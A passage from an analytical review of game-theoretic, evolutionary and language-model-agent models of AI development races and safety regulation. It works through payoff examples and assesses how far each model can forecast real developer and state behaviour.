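| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 2.1 percent for two teams but 0.5 percent for five, because the winner among five is less likely to be weak and reckless.

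Surprisingly, in this model, a rule requiring developers to disclose how capable their AI systems are would usually lead them to take more risks than if they knew nothing about those capabilities.

These forecasts depend heavily on enmity, which measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. A developer that considers a disaster ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1. With *µ* = 1.5 and no information, even fifteen such developers would all choose total safety. The model's predictions are therefore alarming mainly when developers consider losing almost as bad as a disaster.

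The teams don't need to be very sophisticated to reach the equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might cut its safety a little in response to the others' cuts until nobody wants to cut further. In evolutionary race models, teams imitate each other instead of calculating. But Armstrong and colleagues solved their model without comparing it with any real race. Testing it would first require a way to measure capability and enmity.

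### A safety floor that lowers safety

Armstrong's teams face no regulator, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) includes one, along with a supply chain. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both firms. The generalist then raises the product's safety from 0 to *β₀*, and the specialist raises it further to *β₁*. Safer products earn more revenue, and the generalist gets a share *δ* of it. Either firm can leave the market, in which case both earn nothing.

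In the simplest version of the game, the profits are:

generalist: *δβ₁* − *β₀*²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*β₁* − (*β₁* − *β₀*)²

The squared terms are the costs, so each further improvement in safety costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards, first finding the specialist's best response to anything the generalist might do, then the generalist's best choice given that response. The result is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the generalist to anticipate the specialist correctly.

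Without a floor, the generalist chooses a safety level of *δ*/2 and the specialist adds (1 − *δ*)/2 to whatever level it receives, so the final level is always 0.5. The two firms earn the most in total when they split the revenue equally (*δ* = 0.5). The generalist then raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49. Although the product already exceeds this, the rule lets the generalist do less, because the law requires the specialist to make up the difference. The only limit is that the specialist will leave the market if it would lose money.

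In Laufer and colleagues' example, the firms renegotiate their revenue split once they know the rule, and the generalist's share rises to about 88 percent. The generalist raises safety to 0.245, and the specialist then raises it to 0.49, down from 0.50. The specialist earns 0.1225 × 0.49 − 0.245² = 0, so it is only just willing to stay. The generalist earns about 0.37, nearly twice as much as before.

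This example changed both the revenue split and the floor, but the floor alone is enough to lower safety. If the firms still share revenue equally, the generalist does nothing for safety and earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. The specialist spends 0.2401 to reach the floor and receives 0.245, so it makes almost no profit. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter.

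Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will backfire in every game of this form in which the firms share revenue. A floor at or above the level the firms would reach anyway can't backfire. Floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist double safety and raise each firm's profit to 0.25. The firms couldn't achieve this with a promise, because the specialist would profit by breaking it once the generalist had invested. The model therefore predicts that developers will sometimes ask for regulation.

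A forecaster who extrapolated from the generalist's record would expect it to keep raising safety to 0.25 out of habit. The specialist would then still bring safety to 0.5, and the weak floor would change nothing. The floor does harm only if the generalist notices a rule addressed to another firm and works out how to exploit it. Large developers with policy teams probably would notice, but reputation or duties under other laws might stop them from reducing safety.

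The model also assumes that nobody breaks the rule and that specialists can't make a product less safe, although adapting an AI model sometimes weakens its safeguards. In a revised version, Laufer and colleagues say they used a formal model because assessing every regulatory option empirically would be "prohibitive". They solved the model by computer for 105,651 combinations of floors, which shows what it implies but not whether firms behave that way. Testing that would mean comparing developers' safety spending before and after a rule that applies only to their customers.

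### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all important tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

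If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe has a probability of 0.4 and gives every firm a payoff of −20. Winning has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, but if a rival is certain to build AGI anyway, staying out has an expected payoff of −8.

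This might explain why some company heads warn about AI while spending billions on it. In the model, they also have a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to keep up. Laufer and colleagues also predict that firms will want regulation, but because it would hold firms in a supply chain to their promises. Since both models predict lobbying for rules, observing it is not evidence for one over the other.

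In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting chips could therefore increase the danger in a market with few developers and reduce it in a crowded one. The model is based on assumptions about what firms want, not on observed spending, so a regulator would still have to find out which kind of market it faces.

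*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the incentive to race comes from impatience, how much from the contest for the prize, and how much from harm that a firm ignores because it falls on everyone else. The estimates come from calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers to match selected facts. Calibration makes a model more concrete but doesn't test it, because the model would give some estimate even if firms behaved quite differently.

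The same paper summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that reaches a different conclusion about information from Armstrong's. Two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold, beyond which they share a risk of disaster. If the firms can hide their capabilities, keeping to a slower pace is harder. In Armstrong's model, the teams choose once and use information about each other only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms interact over time, they also need information to check that a rival is holding back. To forecast the effect of a disclosure demand, a regulator therefore has to judge whether developers are already trying to restrain each other.

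### Two states and the prisoner's dilemma

Models of states usually have two players, the United States and China. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They choose at the same time, and exactly one will build AGI first.

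The first country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country at the baseline pace has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If their paces are the same, each has an even chance. If at least one country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the danger this creates. The RAND authors leave these values open. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. The expected payoffs, with country 1's first, are:

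| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3.6 − *c*, 8.4 − *c* |
| Country 1: accelerate | 8.4 − *c*, 3.6 − *c* | 6 − *c*, 6 − *c* |

If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 7.4 instead of 6 if the other keeps to the baseline pace, and 5 instead of 2.6 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both kept to the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

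If *c* is 4, accelerating against a country at the baseline pace pays only 4.4, which is less than 6. Neither country then wants to break a mutual restraint. But accelerating is still the best response to a rival that accelerates, since it pays 2 instead of −0.4. The game now has two equilibria, and the countries need to find their way to the better one. The change happens at *c* = 2.4, because the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if

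(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is how much a country gains from accelerating while its rival doesn't, leaving aside the danger. So despite its title, the RAND report treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma only if leaders consider the advantage of going first large enough compared with the danger.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Each earns *C* per round if both keep to the baseline and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. They can follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means keeping to the baseline until either country accelerates and then accelerating for good. The threat holds them back if

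*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left-hand side is what a country loses by ending the restraint, and the right-hand side is what it gains in the round when it breaks away. With the earlier numbers and *c* = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if played once. Suppose also that *C*, *D* and *F* are 0.5, 0 and 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the loss is 5.5 and the gain is 1.14, so restraint holds. If the chance is 50 percent, the loss is 1.5 and the gain is 1.7, so restraint fails. Two countries that restrain each other while AGI seems distant may therefore start racing once they think it is close, even if their preferences and rationality haven't changed.

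The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration, so the forecast also depends on whether they can verify compliance. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that both countries have the same payoffs and beliefs and that the danger is the same whether one or both accelerate. They don't estimate any of the payoffs or compare the model with what the two governments have done, so a forecaster can learn from the report which facts would matter but has to supply them.

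*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control over AI.

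Repeated play makes cooperation possible in Abraham's model and increases instability in Root's. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the countries can use later rounds to punish a broken promise or expect the next breakthrough to end the contest, not just that they will meet again. Root's results are mathematical, like Abraham's, and aren't based on a record of correct predictions about either country.

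### The trust dilemma

Other researchers assume equally rational states but expect cooperation to be possible. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that these assumptions, usually treated as a reason to race, also make racing extremely dangerous, because a state about to fall behind might start a war and a state that rushes might lose control of its AI. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races.

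This is the same kind of game as Abraham's with *c* = 4, and game theorists also call it a stag hunt. The earlier example of two developers that both skimp on testing could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on whether a developer would still skimp if it knew its rival was testing properly.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, from August 2026, makes a similar case against commentators such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The essay compares each outcome with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the probability of catastrophe is above

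*W*/(*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a state whose rival has stopped can't lose.

A made-up example shows how much the disagreement depends on numbers. Let winning alone be worth 10, mutual restraint 6 and a catastrophe −20. Whoever builds superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. A state that races against a restrained rival then expects

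10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*,

which is more than 6 only if *q* is below 4/30, or about 0.13. To complete the game, suppose that losing a race that ends safely is worth 0 and that two racing states are equally likely to win. One state's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | −20*q* |
| Race | 10 − 30*q* | 5 − 25*q* |

If *q* is 0.05, racing yields more than restraint against both a restrained rival (8.5 rather than 6) and a racing one (3.75 rather than −1), so both states race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *q* is 0.2, restraint is better against a restrained rival (6 rather than 4), but racing is still better against a racing one (0 rather than −4). This is a trust dilemma. The states' higher estimate of the danger has changed the game, though they are just as rational as before.

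The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from a catastrophe is −200 instead of −20, the threshold falls to about 0.02. If winning is worth 100, perhaps because a leader expects superintelligence to cure ageing within his lifetime, it rises to about 0.78. It falls if restraint is worth more, for example because ordinary AI keeps improving safely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that only the order of the payoffs in each of its game tables matters, not the particular numbers. But when one outcome is a gamble, its place in that order depends on the size of its possible payoffs and their probabilities, so a forecaster needs both.

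Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but not certain. At *q* = 0.2, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above two thirds, and at *q* = 0.5, only if it thinks that probability is above about 19 percent. A verification system that convinced each state of the other's restraint could therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's view of AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information would not change either state's choice unless a threat backed it.

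The two states must also agree about the danger. Suppose one believes that *q* is 0.05 and the other that it is 0.25. The optimistic state races whatever its rival does. The worried state knows this, and it expects −1.25 from racing and −5 from restraint, so it races too, even though it considers the race disastrous.

Nobody has measured what leaders believe about *q* or how they value the outcomes. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability of disaster at 10 percent or more. With the made-up payoffs, racing is still the better choice at 10 percent, by 7 to 6, but restraint is better at 15 percent, by 6 to 5.5. Both men run companies, and governments may think differently.

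The essay's title is therefore too strong, as is the common claim it disputes. Both sides can do the mathematics correctly and still disagree because they assume different payoffs and beliefs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models show that rational states could stop, which refutes the claim that rationality forces them to race. Neither Katzke and Futerman's argument nor the August essay has been tested to see whether states facing a trust dilemma over AI would cooperate in practice.

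### Explaining a race that has already begun

Tan's model in *The Suicide Region* starts from a failed prediction of standard real options theory. The United States and China accelerated their investment in AGI while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. The theory implies that they should have been slow to invest, because when the outcome of an irreversible investment is very uncertain, an investor gains information and loses little by waiting.

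Tan resolved this puzzle with a preemption game, in which waiting is less valuable because a faster rival may take the prize. In a retitled version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe might be, though many people would expect a big enough disaster to deter anyone.

The right-hand column of the previous table shows how this can happen. Against a rival that is certain to race, a state faces the same probability of catastrophe whether it races or not. Racing is better by 5 − 5*q*, even if the catastrophe costs 2,000 instead of 20. In the left-hand column, where the rival holds back, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Tan's conclusion is therefore plausible if each state is convinced that the other will race, but it doesn't show that they would reject an agreement they could trust.

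The two countries' acceleration is weak evidence for Tan's model because he already knew about it when he built the model and could choose assumptions to fit it, as Friedman could with the wartime cigarette makers. It would be stronger evidence if Tan had published the model before the acceleration, because the model could then have turned out wrong.

Several other models also fit the acceleration. It would occur in a prisoner's dilemma, in a trust dilemma between states that distrust each other, and in the Chicago model with many firms. A forecaster who assumed that countries would keep increasing their investment would have predicted it too. If someone considers three models equally likely and all three imply acceleration, they should still give each a probability of one third after observing it. If acceleration had a probability of 0.9 under one model and 0.3 under another, observing it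 would triple the odds of the first model over the second.

A more informative test would be an event that made both governments much more worried about catastrophe. Tan's model predicts that they would keep racing, whereas in a trust dilemma they could slow down if they could verify each other's restraint. Researchers would have to record the governments' beliefs and means of verification before the event. A slowdown would be strong evidence against Tan's model, but continued racing would be only weak evidence for it, because states in a trust dilemma also race while they distrust each other.

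## Simulations with imitating agents and language-model agents

Most game-theoretic models of AI races assume that developers and states work out their best move. Some researchers have instead simulated actors that copy whoever is doing well, and others have had language models play the developer, the regulator and the public. Neither approach requires fully rational actors, but researchers have rarely compared the results with what real companies or governments did.

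### Copying what works

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population. It began in biology, where successful strategies spread because the organisms that use them leave more offspring. In models of AI policy, strategies spread by imitation, as each actor occasionally drops its own strategy for one that is working better for someone else. These actors simply follow their current strategy. They have no beliefs about each other and can't foresee what a new rule will do.

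Under a common imitation rule, an actor with payoff *f* compares itself with a random member of its own population, whose payoff is *g*, and copies that member's strategy with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*g* − *f*))).

*β* measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. Suppose a developer that skimps on testing earns 2.5 and compares itself with one that tests properly and earns 3.5. The probability that it starts testing properly is 0.525 if *β* is 0.1 and 0.73 if *β* is 1. If *β* is 10, the switch is almost certain. Models usually add a small chance that an actor changes its strategy at random, so that a strategy that has died out can return.

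In a very large population, luck averages out. If a share *y* of developers test properly, that share changes at the rate

*y*(1 − *y*) × (payoff from testing − payoff from skimping).

This is the replicator equation. Testing spreads as long as it pays better, even though no developer has calculated anything.

### Users, creators and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) used these methods to model three populations. Users either trust and adopt an AI product or refuse it. Creators (developers) make the product safe or unsafe. Regulators enforce safety rules or are lax. Each game is played by one randomly chosen member of each population.

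With the values that Alalawi and colleagues used in many of their simulations, adoption is worth 4 to each side. A safe product costs its creator 0.5, enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an unsafe creator costs the regulator another 0.5 and the creator 1.5. An unsafe product is worth only 4*ε* to the user, where *ε* is negative if the product does more harm than good. If the user trusts the product, the payoffs are:

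| Creator | Regulator | User's payoff | Creator's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4*ε* | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | 4*ε* | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, safe creators and enforcing regulators each lose the 0.5 they spent, and everyone else gets 0.

If *x* is the share of users who trust and *z* is the share of regulators who enforce, a safe creator's advantage over an unsafe one is 1.5*xz* − 0.5. Safe development therefore spreads only if *xz* is above one third. When half the regulators enforce, it spreads if 80 percent of users trust (*xz* = 0.4) but declines if only 60 percent do (*xz* = 0.3).

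Enforcement doesn't last. In every row of the table, a lax regulator does better than an enforcing one facing the same creator, so regulators copy the lax ones until nobody enforces. Creators then stop paying for safety. Users end up adopting unsafe products if *ε* is positive and refusing them if it is negative. A larger fine makes no difference because regulators eventually stop imposing it.

One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried is a government reward for regulators that catch unsafe creators. If the reward is 2, an enforcing regulator's advantage over a lax one becomes 1.5*x*(1 − *y*) − 0.5. If all users trust, enforcement spreads while more than a third of creators are unsafe. But enforcement also makes creators safe, and with few offenders left to catch, regulators become lax again, unsafe products return, and the cycle repeats. When unsafe products did more harm than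 good, the simulated populations never developed trust, whatever the reward.

The other remedy is for users to see each regulator's reputation and trust only products overseen by regulators that enforce the rules. In the model, a regulator earns its payoff of 4 only if users adopt the product, so a lax regulator now earns nothing. When all users trust on this condition and all creators are safe, an enforcing regulator earns 3.5 after the enforcement cost of 0.5 and has no reason to change. In populations of 100 users, 100 creators and 100 regulators, this remedy led to trust, safe products and enforcement for both positive and negative *ε*. If enforcement costs 5, the same regulator earns −1 and safety doesn't last.

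This remedy assumes that regulators lose income when people refuse to use AI, which fits competing private auditors much better than public authorities. A government agency with a fixed budget keeps its funding even if people refuse. The European Commission's AI Office also doesn't have a large group of rivals to copy.

### Where imitators and rational players agree

Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund set out the general relation between imitation and rationality in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003). If a very large population starts with every strategy present and converges under the replicator equation, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. It also returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance if every actor would lose by departing from it. The collapse of enforcement is an example, since rational regulators would also be lax.

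The version with rewards never settles, but its averages match the rational prediction. Over a full circle the gains and losses in each share must cancel, so on average a third of creators are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. These are the rates at which rational creators and regulators would be indifferent. If the fine doubles to 3, the average share of regulators who enforce falls to one sixth, while the average share of unsafe creators stays at one third. The earlier inspection game gave the same result only if the developer and the regulator understood each other very well, whereas here they only have to copy their more successful peers for long enough. A forecast for a particular year could still be badly wrong, because the actual shares may be anywhere on the circle.

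Imitation can also choose between equilibria when rationality can't. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled developers that race in pairs for a prize. A developer that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast but loses everything to a disaster with probability *r*. Suppose that *s* is 1.5 and that the prize dwarfs any earnings along the way. If the unit of payoff is the prize divided by the number of rounds a careful developer needs, the payoffs per round are:

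| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless | 1.5(1 − *r*) | 0.75(1 − *r*) |

If *r* is 0.5, carelessness yields a higher payoff than care whether the rival is careful (0.75 rather than 0.5) or careless (0.375 rather than 0), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 0.7, carelessness yields 0.45 against a careful rival, less than the 0.5 from being careful, and the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which rational developers could all be careful or all be careless.

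Imitators will mostly be careless. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, careful developers average 0.25 and careless ones 0.34, so carelessness spreads. From an even split, carefulness spreads only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 0.78. But developers would be better off if they were all careful whenever *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or about 0.33. Between these values, a rule that forced everyone to be careful would benefit the developers. Below 0.33 it would leave them worse off, although the model leaves out harm to the public.

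### A population of five

A hundred creators copying each other is a reasonable picture of small firms that build products on other companies' models, but a poor one of the handful of companies that train the most advanced models, partly because selection needs a large population to work.

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and one developer adopts a practice that earns 1 more than the usual one, regardless of who else uses it. Among five developers, the practice eventually spreads to all of them with a probability of 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for a practice that earns 1 less. Among a hundred developers, the probabilities are about 10 percent and about 1 in 209,000. At this *β*, imitation therefore reliably eliminates less profitable practices in a large population but hardly does so in a small one. If *β* is 1, imitation works much better among five developers, with probabilities of 64 and 1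 percent, but nobody has measured *β* for AI developers.

Copying also works only if a strategy is as profitable for the copier as it was for the original user. A company that sells to hospitals may profit from a reputation for caution that would earn nothing for a company selling entertainment. An imitator reacts to a new rule only after someone else has done well under it, whereas a large developer can have its lawyers read the draft before the rule takes effect. Imitation models are therefore likely to be especially inaccurate for the first year after a rule takes effect. They also limit the available responses. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, creators can't move to another country, which the researchers acknowledge real companies might do.

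Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that linked the release of their models to tests for dangerous capabilities, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. Developers watch each other, so this may be imitation, but all three companies could also have been responding to the same political pressure.

### Language models in the same roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) replaced the imitating populations with language models. Each prompt described the game in words, gave the payoffs, and assigned the model the role of user, developer or regulator. The three agents in each game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and couldn't communicate. The games used Alalawi and colleagues' payoffs, with *ε* set to −0.1 or 0.2, so the agents' choices could be compared directly with the evolutionary results.

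In single games where users couldn't see the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o agents playing users mostly refused to adopt the product. Those playing regulators enforced fairly often, especially when the reward was high, and those playing developers were divided. Imitating populations with a positive *ε* and a low reward had instead ended up with users who trusted unsafe products and regulators who didn't enforce the rules.

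The two language models disagreed most about letting users see the regulator's reputation. These were the typical outcomes of single games under that policy:

| Cost of enforcement | Imitating populations | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | Trust, safety and enforcement | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement | Refusal, unsafe products, lax regulators |
| High (5) | No lasting safety | Mostly trust, safety and enforcement | Refusal, unsafe products, lax regulators |

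Each language model's choices matched the evolutionary prediction at one cost and contradicted it at the other. A government deciding whether to publish regulators' records would conclude that it should if it used GPT-4o, and that it shouldn't if it used Mistral Large. GPT-4o's choices at the high cost also aren't good for the regulator, which gets −1 by enforcing against a safe developer and 0 by being lax.

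The results changed again when the agents played ten rounds. GPT-4o's developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout, so its results moved closer to the evolutionary prediction. Mistral Large's agents cooperated less at first and then recovered, and they mostly ended up with trust, safety and enforcement.

Buscemi and colleagues also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user, an aggressive developer or a strict regulator, in single games with visible reputations, low enforcement costs and harmful unsafe products. Both models then mostly produced users who refused, developers who made unsafe products and regulators who were lax, although GPT-4o had tended to cooperate in this setting before personalities were added. Buscemi and colleagues argue for specifying personalities because the models agreed more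 closely with them. Specifying personalities makes results easier to repeat, but both models could still be wrong about regulators.

The paper's hypothesis is that the models absorbed public mistrust of AI companies and institutions from their training data. If so, their answers depend on both the payoffs in the prompt and opinions about the real world, and a forecaster can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment is better evidence of what GPT-4o and Mistral Large would do if they made these decisions than of what OpenAI or the Commission would do.

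*Media and Responsible AI Governance* (2025), by Nataliya Balabanova and colleagues, adds the media as a fourth player. Commentators can investigate developers or regulators and advise users, who may follow the advice. In both the evolutionary analysis and the language-model simulations, this encourages safe development under some conditions, even when it partly replaces formal regulation. But good investigation costs money, so commentators, like regulators, need an incentive to do it. Media influence on developers is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how strongly they respond to bad press.

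### The right average for the wrong reasons

Buscemi and colleagues could compare their agents only with another model. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares its agents with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. Hundreds of people took part, each playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who cooperated got 7 each, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and players got 0 in every other case.

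Nine openly available language models played this game on a grid of 625 positions, and their levels of cooperation varied widely. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the remaining tests. Like the people, its agents cooperated less over the early rounds and then levelled off. On the grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, and the agents in 29 percent. Individual people differed much more than individual agents, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

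The researchers chose Llama 4 because it matched the average, so that match is less impressive than it looks. The agents did worse in the comparisons of individuals, which are a fairer test. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made some of the round-to-round fluctuations more realistic but did not correct how the remaining agents made decisions.

This matters for safety rules because the same average violation rate can call for very different enforcement. An average of 10 percent across ten developers could mean that each breaks a rule 10 percent of the time, so a regulator has to inspect them all, or that one always breaks it and the others never do, so the regulator needs to find one company. A simulation that makes actors too similar would miss the second case. However, the human players were individuals, and simulating a company with a board and a legal department is a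 different task from predicting how people play in a laboratory.

### A simulated market for AI evaluation

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) influence the market. The simulation contains six developers, a regulator, four types of funder, a body that publishes test scores, a media actor and 51 groups of consumers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, language models decide how the developers spend their money, how the funders invest and whether the regulator intervenes. Fixed rules determine the scores, what consumers buy and what the media cover.

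Dave and colleagues used it to study what happens when the publisher keeps test questions and their weighting secret, which is supposed to stop developers from training for the test. They measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served the consumers whose needs the test was meant to reflect. Secrecy narrowed this gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. On a medical benchmark, for example, the hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning, in which developers had invested heavily, so scores rose even though the models were no better at medicine.

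To check that the result didn't depend on the quirks of a language model, Dave and colleagues reran the simulation with simple programmed rules making the decisions. The effect had the same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks. They also repeated the simulation with other language models. When they tried secret tests with the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

These checks carefully test what causes the result inside the simulation. They don't show that the simulated developers behave like real ones, because both types of decision maker used the same scoring system. In the runs with programmed rules, that system alone accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the effect, much as the market institution produced most of the result with Gode and Sunder's random traders. The programmed and language-model versions may give different results where participants' decisions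 matter more. In one small comparison, the effect on market concentration had opposite signs in the two versions.

Dave and colleagues did not test the simulation against real outcomes. They describe it as a way to generate hypotheses and say it "predicts no real market". They propose using it to study transparency mandates and audits of voluntary safety commitments. Such studies would depend mainly on simulating developers' choices accurately, so agreement on benchmark scores gives little reason for confidence in them.

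### Testing simulated actors on real bills

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of 35 simulations with language-model agents found that 15 were checked only for whether their results seemed plausible. The paper's own benchmark compares simulated actors with the public record, using 1,233 AI laws, bills and other policy documents. The researchers build each actor from dated evidence such as votes, company filings and lobbying disclosures. Language models then forecast whether a bill will pass, whom it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. The test cases date from 2024 onwards, and the training examples are older.

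The results for predicting whether a measure passes show why baselines are necessary. Le and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates for measures that passed and measures that failed, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model given information about the bill scored 0.80, and one also given the events leading up to it scored 0.89. But a forecast based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, only 14 became law, so a forecaster who knows only that a bill is before Congress can predict that it will fail and usually be right. On a set of 329 American bills, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.55. They were shown only the titles of these bills because most of the summaries revealed the outcome.

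Forecasts of who would gain or lose were better. Le and colleagues score these with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A single model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77, while always giving the most common answer scored 0.39. Splitting the job among agents that each played one actor reduced the score to 0.65, and three rounds of discussion between them raised it only to 0.70. Role-play lowered the score because an agent that considers only its own interests misses how the bill affects everyone else.

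A regulator, however, mainly wants to know what a developer will do. Le and colleagues tested this separately on 2,466 pairs of a bill and an actor, with 15 possible actions that included complying, disclosing, lobbying and suing. Always predicting compliance scored 0.12. Two language models scored 0.13 and 0.15 without the actor's history, and 0.25 and 0.18 when given its past actions. A model would score 0.25 if, for example, the actor took four kinds of action and the model predicted one of them along with three wrong ones. The models beat the baseline, but their forecasts are not accurate enough to base a safety rule on.

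The best model also had trouble predicting inaction. The researchers had verified that the actor took no public action in 1,265 of the pairs, so a forecaster who always predicted inaction would have been right 51 percent of the time, although correct predictions of inaction do not count towards F1. When the model that scored 0.25 was given a short history of ten earlier bills instead of the full record, it scored 0.24 and correctly predicted inaction in only 1 percent of these cases.

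Telling language models what a simulated actor wants and fears improved two models' forecasts of gains and losses but made a third's much worse, reducing its score from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding earlier examples of how bills had affected comparable actors brought all three to about 0.7. When forecasting actions, a plain list of the actor's past actions scored 0.19 with one model and 0.24 with another. Adding what each action had targeted and who else was involved lowered these scores to 0.05 and 0.21. Adding the actor's motive for each action instead raised the first score to 0.23 and lowered the second to 0.22. Overall, plain examples from the past helped more reliably than descriptions of interests, which modestly supports forecasting from dispositions instead of stated interests. However, these results concern how these language models use information, and a formal model with well-measured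 payoffs might make better use of an actor's interests.

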